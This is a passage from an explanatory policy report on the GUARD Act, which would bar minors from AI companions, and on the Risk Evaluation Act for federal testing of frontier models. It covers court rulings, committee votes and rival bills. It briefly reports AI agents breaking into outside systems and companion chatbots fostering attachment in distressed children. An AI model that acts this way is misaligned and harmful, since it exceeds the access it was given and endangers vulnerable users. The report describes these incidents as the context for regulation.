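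The flag is much better for privacy, but it protects only children whose parents set it, and only from apps that someone has classed as unsuitable. Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until mid-2024, so a flag would not have kept Sewell out unless the law had classed AI companions as unsuitable. Ambrose's proposal could replace the bill's method of checking ages more easily than it could replace the ban.

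Her other main remedy is parental controls, including time limits and content filters, which she considers better suited to differences between families. At the hearing, Hawley replied by pointing to Jane Doe, who had set screen-time limits, used parental controls and kept her son off social media. Blumenthal compared the companies to a carmaker that sells a car with defective brakes and blames the driver. Doe's experience counts against relying on parental controls alone, though one family's case can't show that they generally fail. Torney also testified that parents had no way to turn off Meta's chatbot.

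Critics also fear that children will lose useful tools. Ambrose warned against cutting them off from the benefits of chatbots, and a shy teenager might practise a difficult conversation with an AI character. Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future, a supporter of the bill, argued in a statement released by Representative Blake Moore's office (2026) that safeguards are more necessary because one product can be a tutor, a confidant and a therapist at all hours. The April text still allows minors to use chatbots for tutoring. They are more likely to lose access to assistants that might count as companions, because a company unsure whether its product qualifies may find it cheaper to exclude everyone under 18.

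### The free-speech question

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and two Supreme Court decisions support different conclusions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that minors have free-speech rights, that games are protected even though they are interactive, and that the state may not create a new category of speech to keep from children. California therefore had to show that its law was necessary to serve a compelling interest. It failed, partly because the studies it cited found correlation rather than cause.

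*Brown* is the main obstacle to the companion ban. The bill declares that protecting children from companions is a compelling interest, but that declaration is not evidence, and opponents could quote Prinstein on the missing research. The GUARD Act also gives parents no choice, whereas California's law let them buy the games for their children. The government would have a stronger answer in the conversation records, which show chatbots addressing a particular child in distress, something no video game in *Brown* did.

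In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to verify their visitors' ages. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to that material, so an age check burdens adults only incidentally and has to pass only a more lenient test. The ruling supports age checks for sexual companions and makes the bill's sexual-content offence easier to defend. It gives much less support to age checks before conversations about loneliness or school, which minors presumably have a right to hold. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged several state laws requiring age checks on social media, with mixed results, and companion rules would probably face similar suits.

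Both decisions assume that speech is at stake. In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she let Character Technologies, the company behind the app, invoke its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reported. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

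That reasoning favours the sponsors, and Blumenthal had argued similarly at the hearing, where he called chatbots a service sold for profit and not free expression. But the ruling is weak support because it was one trial judge's provisional decision, which binds no other court, and the case settled before an appeal could test it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, wrote that strings of words are obviously speech and that the line between an app's design and its content is illusory. He also wrote that the Constitution forbids compulsory age checks online "until we hear otherwise"; *Paxton*, decided soon after the *Garcia* ruling, allowed them for sexual material. FIRE, a free-speech group, urged the trial court in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to allow an immediate appeal on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

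The committee's changes may have made the companion ban harder to defend on this point. The October definition depended on what a chatbot was designed to do, which sounds like product regulation. The April definition depends partly on whether the chatbot's replies suggest "affection or attachment", and regulating the content of replies makes a court more likely to apply the strict test used in *Brown*. The committee also added a clause that would keep the rest of the Act in force if a court struck down one part, so the disclosures and the criminal offences could survive without the ban.

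## How far have the two bills got in Congress?

The GUARD Act has cleared its committee and can go to a vote of the full Senate. The Risk Evaluation Act is still in the committee that received it in September 2025. Two differences help explain this. The bills went to different committees, and competition with China is a much stronger objection to testing frontier models than to keeping children off companion apps. Sponsorship and industry opposition don't explain the gap, because the same two senators lead both bills and the technology industry opposes both.

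### The GUARD Act reaches the Senate calendar

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with four cosponsors. His office reported in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025) that seven more had joined by 10 December, including the conservative Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, listed 15 cosponsors in March 2026. By May the U.S. Senate recorded 19, 13 Democrats and six Republicans, who together with Hawley made up a fifth of the chamber.

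The GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, on which both Hawley and Blumenthal sit. Before the markup on 30 April, the trade association NetChoice urged the committee to reject the bill as an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" that would make companies store identity documents that criminals could steal, Roll Call reported. Parents of children who had harmed themselves or died attended the markup. The committee approved the bill 22–0, and Hawley told Fox News that it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

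The vote makes the bill's passage look more certain than it was. Two days earlier Ted Cruz, who also sits on the Judiciary Committee, had introduced an alternative with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, according to The Daily Signal. The committee has 22 members, so Cruz must have voted for Hawley's bill too. But a senator who votes to send a bill to the floor can still prefer his own bill and object later, as Cruz did to S. 1993 in 2023.

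Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, formally reported the amended bill on 11 May, and the Senate put it on its legislative calendar as No. 406. House members had introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8623, on the day of the committee vote, and the House sent it to two committees.

Being on the calendar makes a bill eligible for a vote but doesn't set a date. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, largely controls what reaches the floor. Hawley demanded that Thune bring the bill up at once and threatened to force the issue if he did not. But a quick vote would usually need unanimous consent, which Cruz or any other opponent could refuse. In June the Senate record showed no action after 11 May, and there appears to have been no floor vote by early December.

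### Alternatives to a ban

Over the summer of 2026, both chambers considered other ways of protecting children online. The House passed a package of child-safety measures by a large margin on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called it "toothless" and wanted to add a legal duty for technology companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. Settling this dispute over companies' responsibility for harm on their platforms would not decide whether minors may have AI companions.

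On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced four bills of its own, which cover addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. One was the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal leads with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) noted that senators would still have to work out their differences with the House. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's access to chatbots. The GUARD Act would instead set the same rule for every family.

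Blumenthal and Blackburn both cosponsor the GUARD Act, so they now have two sets of child-safety bills competing for scarce floor time. The August package has one clear advantage, because the House has already passed legislation that negotiators could try to reconcile with it.

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) also relies on parental controls, but federal law would prescribe them. This partly addresses a complaint from the think tank ITIF, which said in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the GUARD Act has no provision for parental consent. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Mullin (2026) objected to its single mandate for how all teenagers get access to AI.

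John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) in June. It would regulate how chatbots interact with children instead of barring children from using them. Companies would have to assess the risks before offering a chatbot to children, undergo an annual child-safety audit, show children no advertising, and alert parents when a child was in imminent danger. They could not let a chatbot isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence by mimicking human emotions, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A 14-year-old could therefore keep a companion chatbot, but the rule on dependence would be much harder to enforce than an age limit because someone would have to judge when attachment had become unhealthy.

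The bill closest to Hawley's is the CHAT Act 2.0, which Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, announced in July. It too would require age verification, and it would forbid companion chatbots from holding romantic or emotionally manipulative conversations with minors, but minors could still use these chatbots with time limits, break reminders and parental controls. The bill would set separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

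These bills are awkward for Hawley because they let senators support protection from chatbots without supporting a ban. The unanimous votes in two committees are good evidence that senators want to act, but they show little about whether senators agree on how.

After the November election, supporters of online safety laws hoped to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. By 17 November, a package of amendments to the Senate's version included another Hawley bill, written with Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, did not mention the GUARD Act or any of the rival chatbot bills as part of the package. She also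 noted that the Senate had passed a bill in January to let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, but the House had still not taken it up ten months later.

### The Risk Evaluation Act in the Commerce Committee

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Cruz chairs the committee, and neither sponsor sits on it. Blackburn, a committee member, became the bill's second cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) that her influence as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

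In June she was its only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members. In July, *Contact Congress about S. 2938*, from the advocacy site Modern Action, still listed the original referral as the latest action. There is no sign of a markup since.

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They said recent break-ins by AI agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, and added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, published the appeal on 15 September. The Commerce Committee had not acted on the bill for a year, so the senators were in effect asking the leaders to bypass the committee.

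Thune was working on a different AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and even about that one he said only that "we'll see" if it "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not see any proposal ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

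### Rival plans for advanced AI

The Thune–Klobuchar bill matters most to S. 2938's prospects because Cruz was helping to write it. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described it as the bill most likely to lead to action that year, although the negotiators disagreed on how far it should go. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were both saying that the talks had stalled. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Cruz said he was frustrated and that, without bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait until after the election. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch law and wanted independent testing, the main purpose of S. 2938, but had not cosponsored that bill by June.

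On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports, citing Warner's office, that Cruz objected. An objection could also block Hawley and Blumenthal's bill if they tried to pass it that way.

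Two other senators proposed stronger measures. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected neither proposal nor Hawley's bill to advance.

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft bill in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violators could owe up to $1 million a day. For three years, the law would also override state laws "specifically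 regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Preemption gives companies a reason to accept federal rules by reducing the number of state rules they must follow. S. 2938 offers no such relief from state rules. But the House bill lost support among safety groups because of its preemption clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the present minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. His objection has some merit, because Trahan's office confirmed that the bill would take over regulation of what the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois cover.

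The bills also differ over who should oversee developers. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to do it "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than leave it to the national security agencies. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department run classified tests. Secrecy is sensible for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but it would make the programme's quality hard for the public to judge.

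### Competition with China and the limits of promises

Johnson argued that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. S. 2938 would not impose a moratorium, though his argument against one is fair. A developer that took part in the tests could release its model whatever the results. His warning that burdensome rules would stifle innovation is more relevant, because the bill would make companies hand over code and model weights on request or face heavy daily fines.

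President Trump went further, dismissing the warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax" and predicting that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He has a point about existing law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that AI companies could be held to account under the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices and state laws on civil wrongs. But Ohm also warned that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and he asked Congress to make developers strictly liable, without proof of fault. All these remedies also apply mainly after the damage is done, whereas the Energy Department's tests could begin before a model's release.

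Trump's alternative was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, after he and Johnson met AI executives, the White House announced that the executives had signed safety commitments, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company could violate it without breaking the law.

As chair of a Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee, Hawley led the 30 September hearing on AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Blumenthal used it to urge support for S. 2938. Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "just empty declarations". Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stayed closer to the president's position. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both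 stressed the need to keep up with China, but that Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and incident reporting. The hearing publicized the bill but could not advance it, because it was still before the Commerce Committee.

Hawley's best argument for the bill was modest. He told reporters in September that the administration was already doing some informal testing, which he was glad of, and that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue. In June Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A legal duty to be tested might add little work for a company that already cooperates fully. It would matter most if a company refused testing or a president lost interest in it.

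Hawley was also pursuing liability separately. In September he said his planned legislation would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. In October he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill on harm caused by AI agents.
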